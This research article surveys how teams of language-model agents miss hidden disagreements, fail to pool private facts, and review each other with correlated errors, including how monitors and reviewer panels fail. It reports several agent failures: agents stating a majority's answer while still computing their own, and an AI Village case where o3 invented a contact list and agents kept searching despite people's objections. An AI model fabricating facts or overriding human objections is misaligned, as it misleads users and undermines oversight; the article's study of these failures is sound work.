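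When the agents had to invent their own labels, their similarity again caused collisions. In one run, the two agents with unrelated tasks both saved their result as "eighth_term", and the second replaced the first agent's 52 with 77. The first agent read the entry, noted that 77 was wrong and submitted its own answer. In a version of the experiment with different wording, GPT-5 nano agents made 76 reads of values written by other agents. In 61 of these reads, the agent had earlier saved its own entry under the same label, and another agent had overwritten it. Nearly two thirds of the 76 reads used the label "calc" or "temp".

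## Agreement that hides disagreement

When two agents save different numbers under one label, the overwritten entry shows that something went wrong, but a conversation that ends in agreement leaves no such trace. Stated agreement means only that the agents say they agree, regardless of what each would do next. It can mislead in at least three ways. The agents may disagree without knowing it. They may all settle on a poor choice because only one of them has the fact that counts against it. Or an agent may give the others' answer in writing while part of its internal processing still indicates its earlier answer. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another, or may make it worse.

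### Differences that nobody knows about

If asked, the technical lead and the engineer who agreed about Torch would both have said that they understood each other. Liu and colleagues describe this as a paradox, because people who know about a disagreement have usually raised it already, and people who don't know about it can't report it. Someone who reads the transcript can't detect the disagreement either, because the transcript contains none of the hedges, contradictions or corrections that normally reveal one.

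Their method compares what the participants would choose:

1. A model, called the prober, reads the transcript and each participant's public role. It does not see anyone's private goals or assumptions.
2. The prober writes a few multiple-choice questions about what the participants agreed and what should happen next.
3. Each participant answers every question alone.
4. A program checks whether any two participants chose different options.
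5. A filter discards differences that come only from the wording, repeat an earlier question, or concern something the participants had openly debated. In real meetings, the participants do this themselves.

For the Torch conversation, one question might be which codebase the engineer should study first, with Lua-Torch and PyTorch among the options. Because the options are fixed, nobody has to judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. But it is hard to know which questions to ask. The four questions about the release thread exposed the agents' differences because whoever wrote them already knew where the agents differed.

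Hidden disagreements aren't labeled in real transcripts, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 invent pairs of participants, plant disagreements between them, and write dialogues in which neither participant openly debated those disagreements. The test set has 300 of these dialogues. Another model played each participant and answered the prober's questions. The F1 score combines the share of questions that expose a planted disagreement with the share of planted disagreements that the questions expose.

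| Model | Asked to list the disagreements | Writes questions | Writes questions, knowing private goals and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.2% | 49.5% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% | 43.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.3% | 28.0% | 75.8% |

GPT-5.4 scored 49.5%, the best of the nine general-purpose models, and a version of Qwen3-8B that Liu and colleagues trained for the task scored 51.8%. The untrained Qwen3-8B, a small model, did far better than GPT-5.4 when it could read the participants' private goals and assumptions and GPT-5.4 could not, so the models mostly lacked information rather than the ability to reason about it.

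This result is partly built in, since the planted disagreements follow from those goals and assumptions. It is still encouraging for teams of agents. A person's unstated goals are hard to find out, but whoever runs the harness can give the prober the instructions and files that each agent has and the others don't.

Of the planted disagreements, 24.2% were about the meaning of a word, as in the Torch example. The rest concerned matters such as the standard for success, the scope of the work or the procedure. An agreed glossary would therefore miss about three quarters of the planted disagreements.

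Liu and colleagues also tested three probers on 18 real working meetings with 43 participants. The specially trained prober found 2.89 disagreements per meeting that participants confirmed they had not voiced, compared with 1.89 for GPT-5.4. Together, the three probers found 87 distinct disagreements, or nearly five per meeting, so each missed many.

Asking the question may have created some of the confirmed differences, because a person who has never considered a question may form a view on being asked. The study also didn't follow up after the meetings to see which differences, if any, caused trouble.

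### A deciding fact that only one member has

Participants can also agree completely and be wrong, even though the group has the information it needs. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, studied this with a task that researchers now call a hidden profile, in which the facts that everyone has favour the wrong option and facts that only one member has favour the right one.

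In one of their illustrations, three people choose between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, and all are equally convincing.

| Member | Facts for A | Facts for B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2 and 3 | all four | B |
| Y | 1, 4 and 5 | all four | B |
| Z | 1, 6 and 7 | all four | B |
| All three together | all seven | all four | A |

A vote before any discussion would go three to zero for B. The members could correct this by each sharing just one of the facts that only they have. Everyone would then learn two new facts and count five for A against four for B.

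Stasser and Titus give two reasons why this often fails to happen. People tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, which here is B. A fact that everyone has is also more likely to come up, because any member can mention it. Suppose, to put numbers on the second reason, that each member independently mentions any given fact they know with probability 0.3. Then

$$P(\text{shared fact comes up}) = 1 - 0.7^3 \approx 0.66, \qquad P(\text{unshared fact comes up}) = 0.3$$

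On average, the discussion includes 2.6 facts for B (4 × 0.66) and 2.5 for A (0.66 + 6 × 0.3), although A has almost twice as many facts in its favour. Even a member who ignored the repeats and added only new facts to their own would hear 1.2 new facts on average and end up with 4.2 for A against 4 for B.

In the experiment, groups of four students chose among three candidates for student body president. When every member had all the facts, 83% of the 18 groups chose the best candidate. When the facts were spread across the members, 18% of the 38 groups did, although the instructions had warned members that others might have different information. In the groups where each member's facts favoured the same wrong candidate, discussion raised that candidate's support from 61% to 75%.

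Even a complete transcript, which contains every fact, may not solve the problem. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt tested this on people in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*. Participants first received their own information about job candidates, then read a record of a discussion in which the members had exchanged everything. They still hardly ever found the right answer. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt attribute this to people evaluating new facts in light of the preference they already have.

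### Hidden profiles for agents

HiddenBench is a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for language models. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted some from human studies and generated most of the others with GPT-4.1. In one task, four agents decide where to evacuate. They can reach West City by a bridge and East Town by a tunnel, and both have shelter ready. North Hill looks worse, with a school that lacks privacy and a mudslide across its walking trails. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

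- the river is just below the bridge;
- a dam upstream is about to release water;
- a supply truck was heading for the tunnel;
- a massive fire has blocked the truck.

The right choice is North Hill. Taken together, the private facts about the river and the dam rule out the bridge, and those about the truck and the fire rule out the tunnel. An agent that has only one fact from a pair may not realise it is worth mentioning.

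Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. Li, Naito and Shirado also tested people on three of the tasks. People did better than GPT-4.1 after discussion (38.5% against 23.3%) but worse when they had all the facts from the start (60.4% against 73.3%). GPT-4.1 was therefore better than people at deciding once it had the facts, but worse at gathering them through discussion.

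Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models for *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. Each model completed 400 episodes. The majority chose the right option about 85% of the time with Claude Mythos 5, but only 17% to 36% of the time with the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

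Most of these groups did worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two options, because the shared facts pointed to the wrong one. Mythos 5's result shows that the problem isn't inherent in groups of agents, though it still scored about 15 percentage points lower than when working alone.

Anthropic doesn't report how often an agent failed to mention its fact and how often the others heard it and ignored it. HiddenBench provides some evidence on this. On 18 of its tasks, Li and colleagues changed how the agents exchanged information:

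| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of exchanging facts and objections, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent's facts go into its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The last row suggests that these agents used one another's facts well once they had them, and had mainly failed to bring them up. This seems to conflict with Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's finding about people. One possible reason is that the human readers had time to form a preference before they read the discussion, whereas the agents saw everyone's facts before anyone had argued for a choice. If so, an agent that reaches its own conclusion before reading the same complete transcript might make poorer use of it, though HiddenBench doesn't test this.

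In the last row, the facts went into the messages automatically. Instructing agents to share all information helped much less, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy on three tasks from 23.3% to 46.7%. Automatic disclosure is easy when each agent has a handful of facts, but an agent doing real work may have hundreds of pages in its context, and posting all of them would again make the important lines hard to find.

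The arrangement in the third row needs less text. Each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the current favourite may be wrong. Before voting, each sums up the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs. GPT-4.1 gained almost as much from this as from full disclosure.

### Agents that give in

In debates, an agent often changes its answer after seeing that everyone else has chosen a different one. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tests whether such an agent has been persuaded. Its questions require an intermediate fact, which the paper calls the bridge. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is, a model has to connect the church to Spain and then Spain to Madrid. Spain is the bridge, and nobody in the conversation mentions it.

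The test has three steps:

1. The agent answers the question alone. Only questions that it answers correctly go on to the next step.
2. Three scripted peers all state the same wrong answer, such as Rome.
3. The agent answers again. Just as it begins, Ni and Zou examine its internal state for signs of the original bridge.

The researchers chose to read the bridge because reading the answer had failed in an earlier study. In that study, a coordinator told agents which multiple-choice letter to report, whatever they thought. The agents' stated and preferred answers were known to differ, but the readout did not rank the letter an agent preferred first in any of 1,000 cases.

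They read the bridge with the Jacobian lens, a tool that uses a model's intermediate layers to estimate which words the model is poised to produce. The score is how often the bridge appears among the lens's top 100 words or word fragments, minus the same figure for an unrelated place. A score of 0 means the original bridge appears as often as the unrelated place.

Ni and Zou also repeated the test with the agent's first answer hidden behind the words "(answer submitted)".

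| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Bridge score, visible | Bridge score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The bridge scores are for agents that gave in. The original bridge was clearly detectable in three of the four models when the first answer was visible, and in all four when it was hidden. These agents were stating the majority's answer while still computing a step towards their own. The Sagrada Familia question makes the method easy to follow but isn't typical, because in three of the models no agent gave in on a question about a capital. Most agents that gave in did so on questions such as which country somebody was born in, where the bridge is the city of birth.

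Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when the first answer was visible and on 89% when it was hidden. Llama gave in less often when the answer was hidden. A harness can easily hide an earlier answer without anyone intending it, for instance by compacting away an agent's earlier turn. The same model might then appear hard to sway in one harness and easy to sway in another.

### Why a represented premise is not a belief

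Ni and Zou don't claim that the agents privately still believed their first answers. The question alone can bring the bridge to mind. Many people who read about the country where the Sagrada Familia is will think of Spain, even if they have just become convinced that the church is in Italy. The test with the hidden answer suggests that this happens in the models too, since the agents could no longer read the bridge back from what they had said.

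The agents that gave in also showed signs of a bridge behind their peers' answer, though nobody had mentioned that bridge either. So on average, they represented premises for both answers. Ni and Zou didn't test whether a single agent represented both at once. But if representing a premise amounted to believing it, the group as a whole would hold incompatible beliefs.

A belief should also affect what an agent does. To test something like this, Ni and Zou took agents that had given in and pushed their internal state towards the original bridge. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of cases, compared with 8% for a push towards an unrelated bridge. The evidence was less convincing for Qwen3.6-27B, at 19% compared with 9%. The push had no effect in Gemma or Llama, although Gemma's bridge was about as easy to detect as Qwen3.6-27B's. These negative results don't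 show that the bridge plays no part, because the models may use it in a way that this kind of push doesn't affect.

A low score doesn't show that an agent was persuaded, either. In another test, a coordinator ordered every agent to state a particular wrong answer regardless of what it believed. Nothing in that order could have changed an agent's mind about the facts, yet the original bridge fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and almost to zero in the other models. An agent told what to say may not work out its own answer.

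Ni and Zou had copies of the same model debate freely, and compared the majority of the agents' stated answers with the majority of the answers read from their internal states. In the first round after the agents had seen each other's answers, the stated majority was at least as accurate as the internal majority for all four models.

Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, looked for agreement in the internal states of two agents that argued from opposite positions for ten rounds. After an agent changed its stance, its statements showed agreement sooner than its internal state did. But this pattern appeared only in averages over many conversations. Within a single conversation, the internal measure changed direction on more than half of the turns, so it would be a poor way to monitor a particular team.

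### How much of the pressure comes from peers

Even the word "conformity" may claim too much. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, gave models a question, let them answer, and then inserted six lines that all stated the same wrong answer. In one version the lines had no speaker at all, just "The answer is B." They counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer:

| What the model saw before answering again | Correct answers abandoned |
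|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| The wrong answer six times, from numbered people | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer six times, from nobody | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer six times, from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Most of the effect occurred without peers, and simply attributing the lines to numbered people made it slightly weaker. Repeating one line could also be more persuasive than showing the same number of lines from different speakers. The six models had at most 9 billion parameters. In the one family that Hu and Qu tested at several sizes, the larger models were more susceptible, though models above 9 billion parameters may resist better.

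Ni and Zou's scripted peers also repeated one sentence word for word, so some of their agents may have yielded to the repetition rather than to the majority. In a shared transcript, a claim that only one agent made can easily appear six times, because other agents quote it and status reports and summaries repeat it. A model reading the transcript may treat these copies much as it would treat six agents that agree.

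### Separate answers, better questions and a dissenter

A harness can collect each agent's answer before showing it the others' answers. This exposes agents that give in, because the record then shows which ones changed their answers and when. It doesn't help with a hidden profile, where X, Y and Z would each answer B on their own. Their agreement might even seem more convincing because they had answered independently.

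Showing a group its members' separate answers can harm its decisions. *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt) reports four experiments in which groups of people were less likely to solve a hidden profile when members learned each other's preferences at the start. Those members also paid less attention to the facts that came afterwards. It seems better to store agents' separate answers and show them only after the agents have exchanged facts, although the evidence comes from people, not agents.

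Separate answers to a vague question are also of little use. The lead and the engineer would both have agreed, separately, that the engineer should learn Torch. Probing questions help because they are about particular consequences. Liu and colleagues tested them on teams of Qwen3-8B agents, which discussed a task, answered the prober's questions separately, and resumed the discussion if their answers differed. On HiddenBench, this raised success from 24.6% to 35.4%. Asking the agents to reflect on whether any disagreement remained raised it only to 26.2%. We would expect this from the paradox, since the agents can't report a difference they don't know about.

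With 65 tasks, these percentages amount to 16 correct decisions with ordinary discussion, 17 with reflection and 23 with the prober, so chance could account for part of the gain. Extra discussion doesn't seem to explain the gain, because with the untrained Qwen3-8B as the prober, the agents returned to discussion just as often and for nearly as many rounds but got only 18 tasks right. On a coding benchmark, the trained prober raised success from 21.6% to 25.0%, while reflection slightly lowered it.

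Differences may remain even when a prober finds none. The best prober found roughly half of the planted disagreements and about half of those that the three probers found in the human meetings. Its questions would probably also fail to expose an agent that has given in to the majority if the majority's messages are still in the agent's context, because the agent might repeat the majority's answer.

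The third remedy is to make sure that somebody disagrees, and the evidence for this from human groups is fairly good. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) formed groups of three according to which job candidate each member preferred before the discussion. The right candidate was chosen by 7% of groups when all three members preferred the same wrong candidate, 26% when they disagreed but nobody preferred the right one, and 62% when they disagreed and one member preferred the right one. Groups that disagreed talked for longer and brought up more of the facts. One group that started out in agreement chose the candidate everyone liked without mentioning any facts.

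Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit from disagreement, perhaps because their way of creating it worked poorly. The dissenters in the later study believed what they argued, whereas an agent instructed to disagree objects whether or not it has a reason. On three HiddenBench tasks, adding one such agent to a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that Gemini's groups were already coordinating well and that the contrarian disrupted this.

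A lone objection may also have little effect. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) had 20 agents discuss policies such as a compulsory return to the office, and assigned 16 of them a private opinion against the policy. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of these opponents made neutral or supportive statements in public. The agents then saw a message from someone who had serious concerns and asked whether anyone else felt the same way. With seven of the eight models, public opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26% of the scenarios, compared with 48% for GPT-4o.

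These agents were role-playing, and their prompts told them that they wanted to fit in and that most others seemed to support the policy. Without those two instructions, the conformity rate was still 52% to 92%, but this counted neutral remarks as conforming. The dissenter also said only that there were problems and gave no facts, whereas a dissenter in a hidden profile is valuable because they have a fact that the others lack.

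Protecting every dissenter would be risky, because a lone agent can be wrong or lying. In a separate test by Anthropic, an agent chose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet models fell to 62%, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Anthropic points out that making agents more trusting would help with hidden profiles but hurt in tests like this one, and that human institutions avoid this tradeoff by making trust conditional. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with an interest in the outcome but protect a lone witness.

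A harness could do something similar by delaying a decision until another agent has read the dissenter's source and reported what it contains. The others would then have to consider the fact but wouldn't have to take the dissenter's word for it. None of these studies tested such a rule.

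## Whether agreement among agents counts as oversight

When one agent approves another's work, many teams treat that agreement as a check on the work. A reviewer that judges alone has no majority to give in to, so its approval is better evidence than agreement at the end of a discussion. But the reviewer can still be wrong for the same reason as the first agent, and the more often that happens, the weaker its approval is as evidence.

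### Reasons to rely on agreement

Repeating a check removes random errors. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five instances of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, answer the same arithmetic problems separately. A single instance was right 81% of the time, but the most common of the five answers was right 99% of the time. The instances evidently made different mistakes, so wrong answers seldom won the vote.

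Agents can also review far more than people can. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, says that people with too much to approve trust the system too readily, start approving requests by reflex, and may eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work. In practice, the alternative to a reviewing agent may therefore be an overworked person who approves everything.

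Disagreement between two reviewers is also an easy signal to collect, because detecting it doesn't require knowing the right answer. A harness can compare their verdicts on every item and call a person only when the verdicts differ.

### What oversight requires

Oversight means review by someone who can detect errors using an independent standard and has the power to correct them or hold the work back. An independent standard is something other than the reviewers' opinions that can show the work is wrong, such as a test, a source document or the user's instructions. The reviewer also needs access to the evidence, because someone who sees only a summary can't apply the standard.

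Oversight also requires someone to be answerable for the result. Reid and colleagues define oversight in terms of responsible people who can interpret what agents do and intervene. They point out that nobody can sanction an AI system or hold it answerable, so an organisation can't treat an agent's record of good work quite as it would an employee's.

Reid and colleagues describe a case in which several agents came to agree on something false. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and files, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist, until a person ended the search.

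The agents agreed and could cite a file to support their view, but one of them had created that file. The people who objected were right, but their objections had no effect until someone with the power to stop the work used it.

An agent can meet most of these requirements. If a reviewing agent runs the full test suite and the harness blocks any change that fails, the check has an independent standard, evidence and the power to stop. The organisation can then name a person who is accountable for the arrangement. But most of the assurance comes from the tests, and a third agent that reads the same results and agrees adds little. A human sign-off can also fail to meet them, for instance if the person has ten seconds per item and sees only the agents' summary.

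### How often two reviewers are wrong together

Suppose that two reviewers give yes-or-no verdicts and that each is wrong with probability *e*. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the reviewers are always wrong on the same items. The covariance of the two errors is *r* · *e*(1 − *e*), so

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e^2 + r\,e(1-e)$$

The same term raises the probability that both are right, to (1 − *e*)² + *r* · *e*(1 − *e*). With only two possible verdicts, two wrong reviewers always agree. If each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, 1,000 items divide as follows:

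| Error correlation *r* | Both wrong | Both right | Disagree | Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 810 | 180 | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 37 | 837 | 126 | 4.2% |
| 0.6 | 64 | 864 | 72 | 6.9% |
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 0 | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.6, an agreed verdict is wrong almost six times as often as it would be with independent reviewers, and the reviewers disagree less than half as often. A team that tracks only disagreements could therefore conclude that its agents were improving when their errors had just become more correlated.

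Disagreement is still useful at this correlation. The first reviewer is wrong on half of the disputed items, compared with a tenth of all items. A person who reads the 72 disputed items will find 36 of the first reviewer's 100 errors, whereas 72 items picked at random would contain about seven. The person won't see the other 64 errors, because both reviewers made them.

To find those errors, someone has to check some of the agreed items too. In a random sample of 100 agreed items, a careful person would find about seven errors if the correlation is 0.6 and about one if it is 0. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the items that people approve and counting how many they catch. The same test would work for agents that review.

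Adding reviewers helps less than their number suggests. The variance of the average of *n* verdicts is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times the variance of one verdict. By this measure, *n* correlated reviewers are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. Five reviewers with a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.5, and no number of them can count as more than 1/*r*, or about 1.7.

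This figure doesn't determine how accurate a vote will be, because that also depends on which reviewers share which errors. Suppose all five reviewers give the same verdict on a random 60% of items and judge the rest independently. Each is still wrong 10% of the time, and the correlation is still 0.6. Their majority is wrong on 6.3% of items, compared with 0.9% if they always judged independently. When all five agree, they are wrong 7.2% of the time, which in this example is no more reliable than agreement between two.

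### How similar the errors are

Two studies from 2025 found that different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. The 60% figure leaves out how often both models are wrong, so it is not the *r* in the formula.

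Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers slightly more often, but accuracy mattered more. The most accurate models had the most similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The researchers also used models to judge other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

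Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two accurate models will often agree simply by being right. Their measure is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models give the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the probability that two independent models of the same accuracy would. Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Goel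 and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

The models in both studies are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference labels. These are the results for 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for such judges:

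| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six large models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

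Judges from three companies had a correlation of 0.56, close to the 0.6 in the example. Pairs of these judges were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Their vote was still the most accurate in the table, even though they had the smallest effective number. A low effective number means that agreement adds little to what one judge provides, but that one judge may be very good.

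Some of the correlation may come from wrong labels. When a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong on that item. If two judges with independent errors are each wrong 5% of the time and 3% of the labels are wrong, the measured correlation between their errors would be 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels made little difference for ten open-weight judges, but those judges had an error rate of 37%, and wrong labels matter much more for judges that are rarely wrong.

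### Reviewers from different companies

A common remedy is to use a different model as the reviewer. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson recommends that monitors always be different models, ideally from different families, because instances of the same model can fail together.

The evidence that using different models reduces shared errors is mixed. In Hossain and colleagues' test, large models from different companies had about the same error correlation (0.42) as the Gemini models had with each other (0.40). The correlation between large and small models was only 0.07, but the small models gave wrong answers about a third of the time.

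In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) examined why lower correlation may not help. They had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and used two methods to read the verdicts from the models' internal states. With the first method, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Both parts of the formula for joint error depend on the reviewers' error rates, so a reviewer that differs more from the first may not help if it is also less accurate.

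Large panels don't always beat their best member. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Across all items, the panel was right on 72.0% and its best member on 71.8%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a worse result for voting. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

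On the other hand, the panel in *SynthAVE* (2026), which checked product data for online shops, beat each of its members, although its 21 combinations of model and prompt counted as only 2.6 independent judges. Comparing a panel with its best member also hides one of the panel's advantages, because researchers use an answer key to identify that member, and a team without one may not know which judge to rely on.

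Gorbett and colleagues found a way to expose some shared errors without an answer key. They gave each model a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models accept both, they share an error. In the models' written answers, this method exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors. It can't expose errors where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

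### Debate against voting

Developers often have reviewers discuss a case before they decide. Choi and colleagues separated the effect of discussion from the effect of having several answers. They ran five copies of a model on seven benchmarks, using three debate formats of two, three or five rounds each, and compared the results with a vote on the copies' first answers.

| Arrangement | Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy |
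|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five agents, most accurate debate setting | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Five agents, vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

On average, voting alone therefore produced a larger gain than debate. For Qwen, this advantage comes entirely from arithmetic, where the vote reached 99% and the debate setting in the table reached 76%. On the other six benchmarks, both average about 73%. For Llama, the vote is still about two points ahead when arithmetic is excluded. Debate did slightly better on some individual benchmarks, such as the medical questions for Qwen.

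Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of debate. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer and adds one to an answer's weight whenever it sees a peer give that answer. Suppose the weights are 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so each agent is right 60% of the time. After an agent sees five answers, of which three are right on average, its expected weights are 9 and 6, and it is still right 60% of the time. A particular group may drift either way, but the average stays the same, which makes the process a martingale. A vote among five such agents answering independently would be right 68% of the time.

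The model counts answers but leaves out the reasons for them, which is a weakness. An agent that can check a step in another agent's argument should respond more to a correct answer than to an incorrect one, so discussion would raise average accuracy. When Choi and colleagues changed the debates to give correct answers more influence, accuracy improved. Their agents also all had the same question and no private facts. In a hidden-profile task, voting without discussion would usually produce the wrong choice.

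For yes-or-no checking, the gain from discussion seems small or negative. In the *SLMJury* (2026) tests, no debate beat its strongest member. The best panel of three judges was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single judge 89.55%. Debate can also remove disagreements that would have prompted human review, unless the harness records the separate verdicts before the debate.

### What the reviewer has read

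Two reviewers can also make the same mistake because they have read the same thing. As with Cognition's reviewers, those that read the worker's transcript can pick up a mistake from it, while those that start with a fresh context can miss a decision, such as the one to drop an old file format.

Readers of a written argument may not notice what is missing, because the text draws their attention to what it contains. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes a test in which models checked chains of reasoning with planted flaws. The models detected contradictions in 100% of attempts and made-up facts in 95.6%, but missing steps in only 28.4%. A prompt that listed the possible kinds of flaw raised the detection of missing steps from 31% to 79% without more false alarms. A prompt aimed specifically at missing steps raised it to 90%, but led to false alarms on half of the sound chains.

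Agents may not use evidence that is in the record. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 72% of failed agent runs contained evidence contradicting the error before they failed, and that in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) directly tested how a reviewer's context affects its reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in total, a mix of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them with different amounts of context. In the table, F1 combines the shares in the first two columns.

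| What the reviewer had | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the work, in a fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| The whole session that produced the work | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| The work and the original request, in a fresh session | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| The whole session and its own first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper reported that review in a fresh session given only the work beat all the alternatives. Song later found that most findings in one run of same-session reviews appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song excluded that run, and a fresh session was then not significantly better than a single review in the original session. It was still better than a second review in the original session, but those reviews also differed in language.

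In the follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) added reviewers from other companies. One fresh review by Claude plus one by another model found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. But the combination was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the benefit may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. The weakest outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude.

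Song also varied whether the outside reviewers saw the original request. Withholding it raised F1 by two or three percentage points for the Gemini models and made almost no difference for GPT-5.4. Song didn't test whether these differences were larger than chance would produce.

These experiments can't show everything a reviewer loses by starting with a fresh context, because they used planted errors, which nothing in the worker's earlier discussion could have excused. A reviewer that sees too little can raise false alarms. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that audited a customer-support agent from only the goal and the final answer had a false-alarm rate of 33%, although its prompt told it to report a fault only if the answer itself gave a reason to.

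A harness could avoid choosing between the two contexts by asking the reviewer for two verdicts. The reviewer would first judge the work from the user's instructions and raw evidence, such as test results, without the worker's explanation. It would then read the explanation and could withdraw an objection, but only by citing the line that answered it. A person could check whether each withdrawal was justified. None of these studies tested this procedure, and a reviewer that is easily persuaded might withdraw every objection.

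### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act regulates oversight mainly by specifying what people must be able to do. Its Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in hiring, education and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. They must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output and override it, and should be aware that they may rely on it too much. The text of the article on activeMind.legal also lists the power to reverse the system's output and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

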